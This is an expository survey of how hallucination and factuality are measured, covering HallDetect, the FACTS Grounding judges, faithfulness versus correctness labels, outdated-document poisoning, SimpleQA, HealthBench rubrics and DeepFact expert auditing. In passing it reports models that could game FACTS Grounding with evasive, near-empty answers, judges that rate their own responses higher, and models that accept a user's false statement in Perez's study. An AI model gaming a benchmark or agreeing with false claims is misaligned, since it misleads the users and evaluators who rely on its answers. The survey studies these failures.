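HallDetect, a detector published in August 2026, handles sentences that combine information by splitting the response into atomic claims and comparing each claim with pieces of the document of different sizes. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar designed it to run on a single consumer graphics card (*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, 2026).

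A small language model first extracts the claims, keeping the original wording. The program then divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which makes at most 31 chunks in all. An NLI model compares every claim $c_i$ with every chunk *k*, and the claim's score is the strongest support minus the strongest contradiction:

$$s_i=\max_k P(\text{entailment}\mid k,c_i)-\max_k P(\text{contradiction}\mid k,c_i)$$

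In the example about Curie, "was born in Warsaw" and "won a Nobel Prize" would become separate claims, each with its own supporting sentence. If a claim still needed two distant sentences to support it, a larger chunk could include both.

The hallucination score for a response with *n* claims is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores:

$$1-\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}s_i\right)^{1/n}$$

If any claim scores zero or less, the response's hallucination score is set to 1. The detector flags responses at a threshold of 0.5, so one claim with more evidence against it than for it is enough to get the response flagged.

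Claims that the document doesn't mention are a harder case. The NLI model finds little in the document that supports or contradicts them, so they score close to zero. Suppose one such claim scores 0.01 and every other claim in the response scores 0.95. A response with three claims gets a hallucination score of 0.79 and fails, but one with ten claims gets 0.40 and passes. If the unmentioned claim had scored −0.01 instead, both responses would have failed. A tiny difference in the NLI model's output can therefore decide whether a long response with an invented detail passes.

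Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect with three small language models from 2024 as claim extractors. On a set of news summaries, its F1 for detecting hallucinated summaries was between 0.734 and 0.771. HallDetect's NLI model scored 0.638 when it compared the whole document with the whole summary. This simpler method caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, while HallDetect caught at least 96%. However, between 36% and 42% of the summaries HallDetect flagged were not hallucinated.

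Results on other kinds of text were less consistent. On summaries of dialogue, almost four in five flags were false alarms, and F1 was at most 0.362, although the other methods did no better. On biomedical questions, F1 ranged from 0.455 to 0.672 depending on the extractor. A basic measure of similarity between the source and the answer scored 0.603.

Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck or SummaC, and they call the MiniCheck comparison the most important next experiment. They also changed the claims and the chunks at the same time, so the results don't show which change helped more.

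### FACTS Grounding and whole responses

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, scores each response as a whole. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each prompt contains a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. People wrote the requests, which ask for answers, summaries or rewritten text on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. The researchers left out requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics, so the scores don't cover errors in those tasks.

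FACTS Grounding counts a response as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, which excludes greetings and opinions. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every response. A model's score was the percentage of its responses judged accurate, averaged across the three judges. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average.

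Under this rule, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, if asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The judges also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and a response counts as inaccurate if all three decide that it doesn't. This check lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

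The check for evasive answers is probably too lenient. In a test on 450 labeled responses, the judges' macro-F1 was only 55 to 61. Based on the published error rates, each judge appears to have missed between 63% and 81% of the evasive answers. Requiring all three judges to agree that an answer is evasive would let more through.

### What the judge validation found

Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges' verdicts on grounding against human labels. They report 402 responses, 87% grounded and 13% ungrounded, but their error rates are consistent with 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded responses, or about 85% and 15%. They tried seven prompts with each judge and chose the one with the highest macro-F1. The last row of the table gives the scores for a hypothetical judge that accepts every response, using the counts of 344 and 62.

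| Judge | Macro-F1 | Plain accuracy | Grounded responses rejected | Ungrounded responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 87.0% | 5% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 83.5% | 11% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 80.5% | 17% | 32% |
| Accepts everything | 45.9 | 84.7% | 0% | 100% |

A judge that accepts every response has higher plain accuracy than Claude or GPT-4o. Most of the responses are grounded, so missing all 62 ungrounded ones lowers its accuracy by only 15 points. Gemini had the highest plain accuracy but accepted more than half of the ungrounded responses. Macro-F1 reveals the problem because it gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight, and a judge that never rejects anything has an F1 of zero on the ungrounded ones.

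The prompt mattered a great deal. When it asked for a single verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded responses. When it asked for a label for each sentence, with a supporting excerpt where one existed, GPT-4o passed 32%. Gemini's share fell from 95% to 56% with the same change. Even when a benchmark reports one verdict per response, the judge can do better by checking each sentence separately.

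The judges' different error rates affected the published scores. On the public prompts, Gemini scored every model 9 to 21 points higher than GPT-4o did. Both judges accepted more responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash than from any other model, but a figure such as "85% grounded" depends heavily on which model is the judge.

### The new judges in version 2

Version 2, released in December 2025, kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judges' instructions. Cheng and colleagues tested the old and new judges on a different set of 320 labeled responses. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall they published.

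| Judge | Version | Macro-F1 | Grounded responses rejected | Ungrounded responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 65.3 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 65.2 | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 59.7 | 12% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 56.9 | 1% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 53.2 | 21% | 72% |

Macro-F1 improved by 5 to 12 points, depending on which judges are compared. The new judges' 65 is lower than the 70 to 71 reported for version 1 only because the test responses were different. The old judges did much worse on the new set than on the old one. GPT-4o, for example, passed 71% of the ungrounded responses, up from 32%. A judge's error rates on one set of responses may therefore not hold for another.

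The new judges catch more errors but also reject more grounded responses. Their plain accuracy was 75.9% and 71.6%, lower than the 78.8% that accepting every response would score. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the judges tested, 80.9%, but it accepted 85% of the ungrounded responses.

These error rates also affect how to read the version 2 scores. On average, the two new judges accepted 78% of the grounded test responses and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If those rates applied to every model, one that never made an ungrounded claim would score about 78%, and one that made such a claim in every response would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-place score of 74.2% would then be close to the maximum. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, which is below that minimum, so either the judges' error rates differ between models or o3 lost many points for evasive answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash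 and GPT-5, which came second and third, also helped to judge the responses.

### Averaging sentences or failing the whole response

Suppose a model writes 100 responses of ten sentences each, and 98% of its sentences are accurate. The average over sentences is 98%, wherever the 20 errors fall. With all-or-nothing scoring, the result depends on how the errors are distributed:

| Distribution of the 20 errors | Average over sentences | Responses without an error |
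|---|---|---|
| Each in a different response | 98% | 80% |
| Independent of one another | 98% | about 82% (0.98¹⁰) |
| All in two responses | 98% | 98% |

All-or-nothing scoring is also more sensitive to small improvements. If sentence accuracy rises from 98% to 99% and errors are independent, the share of ten-sentence responses without an error rises from 82% to 90%. This makes strong models easier to tell apart, but a two-point lead in sentence accuracy can look like a much larger lead in reliability.

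SummaC-ZS averages sentence scores, which can hide a serious error in a long text. If an invented sentence scores 0.04 and every other sentence scores 0.98, a three-sentence summary gets 0.67 and a ten-sentence summary gets 0.89. Using the lowest sentence score instead would give both summaries 0.04.

The lowest score has often worked less well than the average. When Laban and colleagues replaced the average with the lowest score, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, even though several of their datasets label a summary inconsistent if it contains any error. Faujdar and Kadvani found that the average gave a higher AUC (0.683 against 0.633), while the lowest score gave a slightly higher F1 (0.648 against 0.623).

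False alarms are a likely reason, because they add up when every sentence has to pass, just as they do when every atomic fact in a sentence has to pass. If a verifier accepts 89% of supported sentences and its mistakes are independent, a fully accurate ten-sentence response would get an average sentence score of 89%, but all ten sentences would pass only 31% of the time.

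## What goes wrong when support by a source is read as truth?

Someone who reads a faithfulness score as a measure of truth will count true statements as errors if the source omits them, and false statements as correct if the source contains them.

### True additions counted as hallucinations

True details that a source doesn't contain distort much of the research on hallucination detectors, programs that try to flag false answers without seeing the right one. To test a detector, researchers need many answers labeled as accurate or inaccurate. They often label the answers automatically, by comparing each one with a short reference answer from a question dataset. Valjakka and colleagues tested how well such labels match human judgments of factual correctness.

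The study used 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, which gave 900 answers. One annotator checked all the answers for factual correctness and labeled 401 as hallucinated and 499 as accurate. A second annotator labeled 300 of them, and agreement between the two annotators had a kappa of 0.81.

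Seven LLM judges then labeled the same answers. The faithfulness prompt had them treat the reference as the truth, use no outside knowledge and flag any claim the reference didn't support. The correctness prompt had them flag only contradictions and false specific details. The researchers also tried an NLI model, which flagged an answer if the reference probably didn't entail it, and similarity metrics. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words.

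The table covers four of the judges and the other main methods. The kappa range shows agreement with the human labels across the three models that wrote the answers. The error rates, calculated from the published counts, pool all 900 answers.

| Method | Kappa | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.02–0.31 | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.62–0.78 | 15% | 12% |
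| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 0.19–0.53 | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini, correctness prompt | 0.63–0.77 | 12% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.69–0.74 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.71–0.76 | 11% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B, faithfulness prompt | 0.23–0.37 | 43% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 0.22–0.47 | 5% | 65% |
| NLI model | 0.03–0.05 | 94% | 1% |
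| ROUGE-L | 0.35–0.47 | 13% | 49% |
| BERTScore | 0.32–0.49 | 29% | 31% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 accurate ones. Its kappa on those answers was 0.02, barely better than chance, compared with 0.62 with the correctness prompt.

About 99% of the NLI model's errors were false alarms. It put the hallucination rates of all three models at 95% to 96%, while the rates based on human labels ranged from 38% for Gemma to 51% for Mistral. Someone relying on the NLI model would conclude that the three models were equally unreliable. Even with the best possible threshold, its kappa was only 0.22 to 0.40.

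Similarity metrics have trouble with long answers. Asked which city the River Yarra flows through, a model named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference answer is just "Melbourne", so only one of the model's 19 words matches, and its ROUGE-L score, in the usual F1 form, is about 0.10. Several earlier papers used cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5, which would reject this answer. How much this affected their results depends on how long their models' answers were. Valjakka and colleagues tuned their thresholds to between 0.03 and 0.10, but ROUGE-L then missed almost half of the hallucinated answers. At such low thresholds, a wrong answer can pass with only a few matching words.

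Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts changed little with the prompt, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. The faithfulness prompt defined unsupported claims as hallucinations, and GPT-5.4 may have applied that definition more literally. An evaluator who wanted to measure faithfulness might therefore prefer GPT-5.4's verdicts. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differed.

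The correctness prompt also made all seven judges miss more errors. GPT-5.4 missed 47 of the 401 hallucinated answers instead of 4, and Llama-3-8B missed 260 instead of 108. Llama could probably apply the correctness rule itself, since every judge had passed a test of it on six simple cases. But deciding whether an added date is false often requires knowledge that the reference doesn't contain, and a small model may lack it.

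### Testing the explanation

The correctness prompt was longer than the faithfulness prompt and set out the decision as a series of questions, which might have improved the verdicts by itself. To separate this effect from that of asking about correctness rather than faithfulness, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each prompt. The table shows the model's kappa on all 900 answers, with the false alarm rate in brackets.

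| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 (53%) | 0.305 (64%) |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 (12%) | 0.739 (11%) |

The improvement in kappa came almost entirely from changing the criterion from faithfulness to correctness, which raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and 0.434 with the structured ones. Adding structure to the prompts raised it by only 0.025 under the correctness criterion and lowered it by 0.104 under the faithfulness criterion.

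In another experiment, the researchers kept the short faithfulness prompt and changed the answers. They started with 140 answers that both annotators had judged accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened each one to the part that answered the question by only deleting words. Human reviewers, who didn't see the judge's verdicts, rejected two of the shortened versions, which left 138 pairs.

The average answer length fell from 48 words to 16, and GPT-5-mini's false alarms fell from 73 (52.9%) to 32 (23.2%). The model changed its verdict from hallucinated to accurate on 45 answers, including the one about Melbourne, and from accurate to hallucinated on 4. Another of the 45 correctly named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then gave its publication date and described the plot.

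True additions therefore caused many, but perhaps not all, of the false alarms. The reviewers checked only that each shortened answer still answered the question, so some may have contained extra material.

The size of the effect may differ in other settings. The reference answers were short, often just a word or a name, so the models' answers could easily add true details that the references lacked. The models that wrote the answers were small, and all the questions were in English. The main results rely on one annotator's labels, and the two annotators did not settle their disagreements.

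With the correctness prompt, the judges also disagreed with the main annotator more often on longer answers. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Another 258 answers broke off mid-text because they reached the length limit, and the judges disagreed with the annotator slightly more often on those. The study did not test whole reports or biographies, which are much longer.

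### When faithfulness is the right target

Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to questions without a supplied document, and accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and answers based on retrieved evidence. Minutes that include a true fact nobody mentioned are an inaccurate record of the meeting, so flagging that fact is correct, although the same verdict on the Melbourne answer was a false alarm.

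Faithfulness also matters to readers who need to check an answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) argues that users of knowledge-intensive applications often care more about being able to verify an answer than about its correctness alone. A correctness score doesn't measure verifiability because, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out, an answer can be right even when its citations don't support it.

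Support by a source is also different from the source's quality, because a summary can follow a poor page closely or misreport a good one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, treats support and source quality as separate questions.

### Faithful answers to a wrong source

A faithfulness score can't reveal an error in the source. Such errors also limit methods that make models more faithful. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) presents a method that uses retrieved documents to adjust the probability of each next token, and acknowledges that the method may faithfully reproduce incorrect content.

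*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measures the harm done by outdated documents, using 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources with dates show that the accepted answer has reversed. Poisoning occurs when a model answers correctly without a document but incorrectly when given an outdated one. Across four open models and the four fields, poisoning rates ranged from 17% to 91%. When the models received up-to-date evidence instead, they followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. A checker that compares answers only with the supplied document would reward a model for following it, whether the document was outdated or current.

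For 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old evidence and changed only the date for which the model had to answer, and the models adapted only modestly. When the researchers also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, the larger models switched to the appropriate answer almost every time. A verifier that compares answers with old documents would probably also need information about when those documents stopped applying.

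An outdated document can also do more harm than no relevant document. In *HoH* (2025), models often produced harmful misinformation with too much confidence when they retrieved only outdated passages. When they retrieved neither relevant nor outdated passages, their accuracy was low, but they showed more uncertainty and gave fewer harmful answers.

Some evaluations therefore report support and correctness separately. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, compares each answer with a gold answer and also measures the share of the answer's atomic claims that the retrieved documents support. It distinguishes this share from legal correctness. An answer that faithfully describes the wrong case could score well on support but poorly on accuracy.

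*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) compared support with truth for individual statements. Experts judged whether each statement was true, and the researchers grouped the statements by the evidence the model had cited: a relevant retrieved passage, an irrelevant one, a source the model had generated itself, or none. Statements supported by relevant passages were true most often. Faithfulness can therefore be a useful sign of correctness when the documents are relevant and reliable.

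### Labeling origin and correctness separately

Researchers can also label a claim's origin and its correctness separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) does this for answers about city neighborhoods. A program collects map and population data for the area within walking distance of a chosen point, then calculates figures such as population density. A model receives these figures in a short brief and answers three questions about the area. The third question includes a false statement that the brief contradicts.

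For each claim, Perez first asks whether it could have come from the brief or must have come from outside knowledge, then whether it is correct. The examples below come from a passage Perez invented about central Paris.

| Origin | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The brief | The area has 8,440 residents, as the brief states | It has over 90 restaurants, although the brief records 79 |
| Outside knowledge | It is in the Marais, which the brief does not mention | It has three metro stations, for which there is no support |

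A strict faithfulness score would count the claims about the restaurants, the metro stations and the Marais all as failures. The separate labels show that the model misread its evidence about the restaurants, made an unsupported claim about the metro stations and correctly recalled the neighborhood's name.

Perez tested 16 configurations of 11 open-weight models on locations in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, repeating each set of questions ten times. In Chicago, Llama 3.1 8B correctly said in its first two answers that the brief listed no supermarket. The third question falsely stated that there were supermarkets within an easy walk, and the model accepted this in eight of the ten runs. The Gemma 3 and Llama models often accepted the false statement, and 9% to 16% of their claims were hallucinations. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 accepted it less often, and at most 2.1% of their claims were hallucinations.

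In Hanoi, almost every model accepted the false statement that hardly anyone lived in the area, but hallucinations stayed near zero. The models used the brief to defend the statement, for example by calling its figure of 7,131 residents low. Perez's scheme counts these errors as misreadings of the brief. It can therefore label the same willingness to agree with the user differently, depending on whether the model can find something in the brief to justify agreeing.

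The origin of a claim can be hard to label. Claude Fable 5.1, the LLM judge, agreed with a human annotator on 85.0% of 2,203 claims, with a kappa of 0.685 for the four categories. Merging the categories into "acceptable" and "error" raised agreement to 91.6% and kappa to 0.74. In 88 cases, the annotator traced an acceptable claim to the brief while the judge attributed it to outside knowledge. One such claim was that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce.

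The scheme doesn't detect errors in the brief. Perez checks claims that come from the brief only against the brief, which also takes precedence when it conflicts with outside knowledge. If the map data had missed a supermarket in Chicago, a model that repeated the omission would get credit, while one that correctly recalled the supermarket would be marked as hallucinating. Anyone can recalculate the figures from the public data, but this only checks the calculation and wouldn't reveal errors in the data.

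To find claims that faithfully repeat an error, an evaluator has to check each one against the document and also against independent evidence. Suppose the two checks on a response with 100 claims give these results:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the document | 80 | 8 |
| Not supported by the document | 9 | 3 |

The document supports 88% of the claims, and 89% are true. The percentages are almost the same, but the two checks give different results for 17 claims. Eight of these are supported but false, so the document needs to be corrected. The other nine are true but unsupported, and they need another source or, in a summary, need to be deleted.

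## How reliable are the labels that people and experts provide?

Mistakes in human labels distort any test that uses those labels to score a verifier. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 95%, and a verifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes scores higher. People can prepare labels before a model answers, as gold answers or as rubrics (lists of what a good answer must contain), or they can judge the claims in a text after the model has written it.

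| What people provide | What it can measure | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A gold answer to a fixed question | Whether a model gets one fact right | Everything else in the response |
| A rubric for a fixed question | Whether a response includes what it should and avoids the errors the writers foresaw | Errors nobody foresaw |
| Verdicts on the claims in one text | How much of that text is right | Omissions, and every other text |

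Researchers can use the same gold answers and rubrics to evaluate any new model. They mostly use verdicts to test verifiers, because a verdict applies only to the text that a person checked.

### How gold answers are made

FACTS Parametric is the set of memory questions in the FACTS suite. Cheng and colleagues built its 2,104 questions in four steps.

1. They collected questions that reflected the interests of many users, favored the least common topics, and used language models to select questions with one short, stable answer.
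2. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each question using web search. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the draft.
3. Five open-weight models tried the questions without search. The researchers discarded every question that any of them answered correctly.
4. Three annotators independently checked each question and answer online and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. If they found none, the question was out. They could also propose a small correction, which a new annotator then reviewed.

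The Wikipedia requirement makes wrong answers easier to interpret. Models' training data probably includes Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall a fact it was trained on.

The third step makes the questions harder, but it also concentrates mistakes. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 drafted answers are wrong and that, for 80% of the other questions, at least one open model gives the correct answer. The filter keeps 194 questions with correct drafts. It also keeps nearly all 30 with wrong drafts, because a model's correct answer doesn't match a wrong draft. The share of wrong drafts rises from 3% to 13%. The annotators who have to find them see the drafted answer while they check it, which may make them more inclined to accept it.

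To build SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*) had one person write each question and its answer, and a second person answer it without seeing the first answer. They kept 4,326 questions on which the two people agreed and for which the pair had found sources on at least two websites.

A third person then answered 1,000 of these questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, 15 of them mistakenly. Seven answers were incomplete, and in six cases the third person had contradicted their own source. The other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions and reputable sources that disagreed. One question had two correct answers because an exhibition had displayed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error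 rate at about 3%. The true rate could be higher, because this check can't detect a mistake that all three people made.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 questions. Most of the removed questions did not have wrong answers.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Another question used the same source page | 1,231 |
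| Another question was very similar | 431 |
| The source's publisher restricts AI developers' use of its pages | 809 |
| Some topics and types of answer were too common | 637 |
| The question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted | 145 |
| Leading models all answered it correctly | 73 |

Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions from the original benchmark, but only 145 of them because of doubtful answers. Most had other problems. The benchmark had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. But Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources only after the other cuts had left 1,218 questions, so they rejected 12% of those they checked. This is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. One likely reason is that Haas and colleagues had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models are usually marked wrong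 on a question whose gold answer is wrong.

Correcting the benchmark changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score even though the model stayed the same. Its F1, which here combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 after the researchers removed the doubtful questions. It rose to 58.4 when they accepted a range of values for numerical answers. Removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6.

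The ranges make grading more consistent but don't establish which number is right. The gold answer for the length of a 1989 cycling race in Cape Town is 105 km, and the new version accepts anything from 103 to 107 km, so an answer of 103 km that was wrong under the old rule is now graded as correct. Another question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the accepted range extends about 105,000 either side of the gold answer.

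Haas and colleagues also tell the grader to ignore everything except the direct answer, unless the rest contradicts the gold answer. A response that correctly names Barack Obama's daughters but gets their birthdays wrong therefore counts as correct. This prevents true additions from being marked as errors, but one can infer little from a SimpleQA score about the accuracy of a long response.

### Rubrics of required facts

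A rubric can cover more of a response than a gold answer can. For each of about 1,500 image questions in FACTS Multimodal, annotators listed relevant facts and marked some as essential. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the rubric, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of an alphabet mural included all four essential facts but gave the wrong position and color for the artist's signature. The rubric listed the signature as a non-essential fact, so the judge caught the error and the response failed.

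The judge can be only as accurate as the rubric. One question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what year "it" was introduced, and the rubric gives 1949. The model answered that the type dated from 1939 and that this engine was built in 1945, which the judge called a contradiction. But a locomotive can be designed, built and introduced in different years, and the question is ambiguous about which year is wanted.

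Applying the rubric also introduces errors. When Cheng and colleagues compared the automatic judge's verdicts with human ones, the judge caught 78% of the responses with contradictions, but 37% of the responses it flagged had none. It also rejected 36% of the responses that people had judged complete enough.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses rubrics that include required actions as well as facts. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. If $p_i$ is the value of criterion *i*, the score is

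$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{met}}p_i}{\sum_{p_i>0}p_i}$$

with negative results raised to 0. In one conversation, a user has a hemophilia patient who is still bleeding despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific dosing, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. A response that mentioned fluids but neither emergency help nor a specific dose got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, so it scored 0. Had it begun by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68.

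Rubrics can therefore penalize a dangerous omission, which factual precision can't do. But HealthBench also grades communication and how well a response follows instructions, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean 68% of the facts are right.

Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The physicians considered a criterion met 77% of the time. Two people giving positive verdicts at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians' kappa is a little under 0.4.

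Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient graders don't explain the disagreement. Differences between the criteria they applied accounted for 15.8%. Missing information or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Fuller, clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although these problems explained only about 3% of its variance. By majority vote, three language models classified about 70% of the criteria as concerning what a response should do rather than matters of fact.

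### Errors that a rubric does not anticipate

A physician who writes a rubric can't predict every false statement a model might make. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss such errors. They took medical responses from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or a fabricated study. They then graded both versions with the same rubric. On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the two versions often got the same score, in one example even though the inserted error was a hundredfold overdose.

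Rubrics worked better when they named specific facts to check. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. On the hardest pairs, a detailed rubric reached 0.792 (guessing would give 0.5). Without the criteria that checked specific facts, it fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

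To confirm that the inserted errors mattered, clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 pairs of responses, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, about what chance would produce when 80.3% of verdicts are positive, so both must have considered the error important in 76 of the 117 pairs. Many of the missed errors were therefore probably serious, but the reviews don't reliably show which ones.

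Adding a criterion for a known type of error helped, as did checking the response against retrieved evidence. Both methods also flagged some of the original responses.

### Specialists checking research reports

Labelling the claims a model actually makes removes the need to anticipate its errors, and specialists seem the best people to do the labelling. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists on deep research reports, which are long literature reviews written by models that search the web.

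The specialists were PhD students in five areas, including public health and control theory, and each had published a first-author paper in their field. They wrote research questions within their specialties and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favoring claims important or likely to be wrong. Each claim was a whole sentence and counted as unsupported if any part lacked support. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

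The hidden tests were claims with known answers. They made up about a quarter of the items, with 143 among the 621 claims in the test set. Huang and colleagues made 120 of the 143 false by altering real sentences. In one they swapped two studies' authors, and in another they changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that they had confirmed in the cited source.

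Without AI verdicts, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 120 out of 143 (83.9%), although Huang and colleagues describe the mix as one supported claim to four unsupported, which would give 80%. The specialists were evidently too trusting. They made 56 mistakes, and at most 23 of those could have been rejections of supported claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 unsupported ones, assuming that the score counted only whether a claim was supported.

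This result doesn't mean that 39% of their other labels were wrong. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported, according to the final labels. The table shows results for three invented annotators on both mixtures.

| Annotator | Accuracy on hidden claims | Accuracy on ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting: catches 55% of unsupported claims, accepts 91% of supported ones | 61% | 81% |
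| Suspicious: catches 90%, accepts 70% | 87% | 75% |
| Rejects everything | 84% | 27% |

The trusting annotator matches the specialists' score on the hidden claims but does better than the suspicious annotator on ordinary claims. The hidden claims mostly test whether annotators notice false statements, so overall accuracy on them is a poor estimate of the whole dataset's quality.

### The Audit-then-Score loop

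Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at reviewing arguments than at labeling difficult claims from scratch. Their method, Audit-then-Score, treats each label as provisional:

1. Experts label the claims, which creates the first version of the benchmark. Each claim has a verdict and, as the benchmark develops, a written reason for it.
2. An AI agent, the challenger, checks every claim and gives its own verdict and reason.
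3. Wherever the challenger disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence as an objection.
4. An auditor, here the original expert, compares the two sides and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
5. The accepted changes create a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the challenger against it.
6. A new challenger starts the process again from step 2.

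The experiment had one round without agents and three rounds of auditing.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

Round 0 took 65.5% of the experts' time, so the later improvements took comparatively little. In a simulation, auditing only a random quarter of the disagreements raised accuracy to 76.2% by the end.

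After the first audit, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims was still below the 83.9% they would have scored by rejecting every claim. Their final accuracy of 90.9% is ten claims better than that, so greater suspicion alone can't explain it, though it could explain part of the rise. The final labels were wrong on 13 hidden claims. If all 13 were true, the experts rejected more than half of the 23 true claims.

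### Better experts or better agents?

The published breakdown of one audit, whose totals match round 1, helps to separate the experts' contribution from the agent's.

| Verdicts before the audit | Hidden claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

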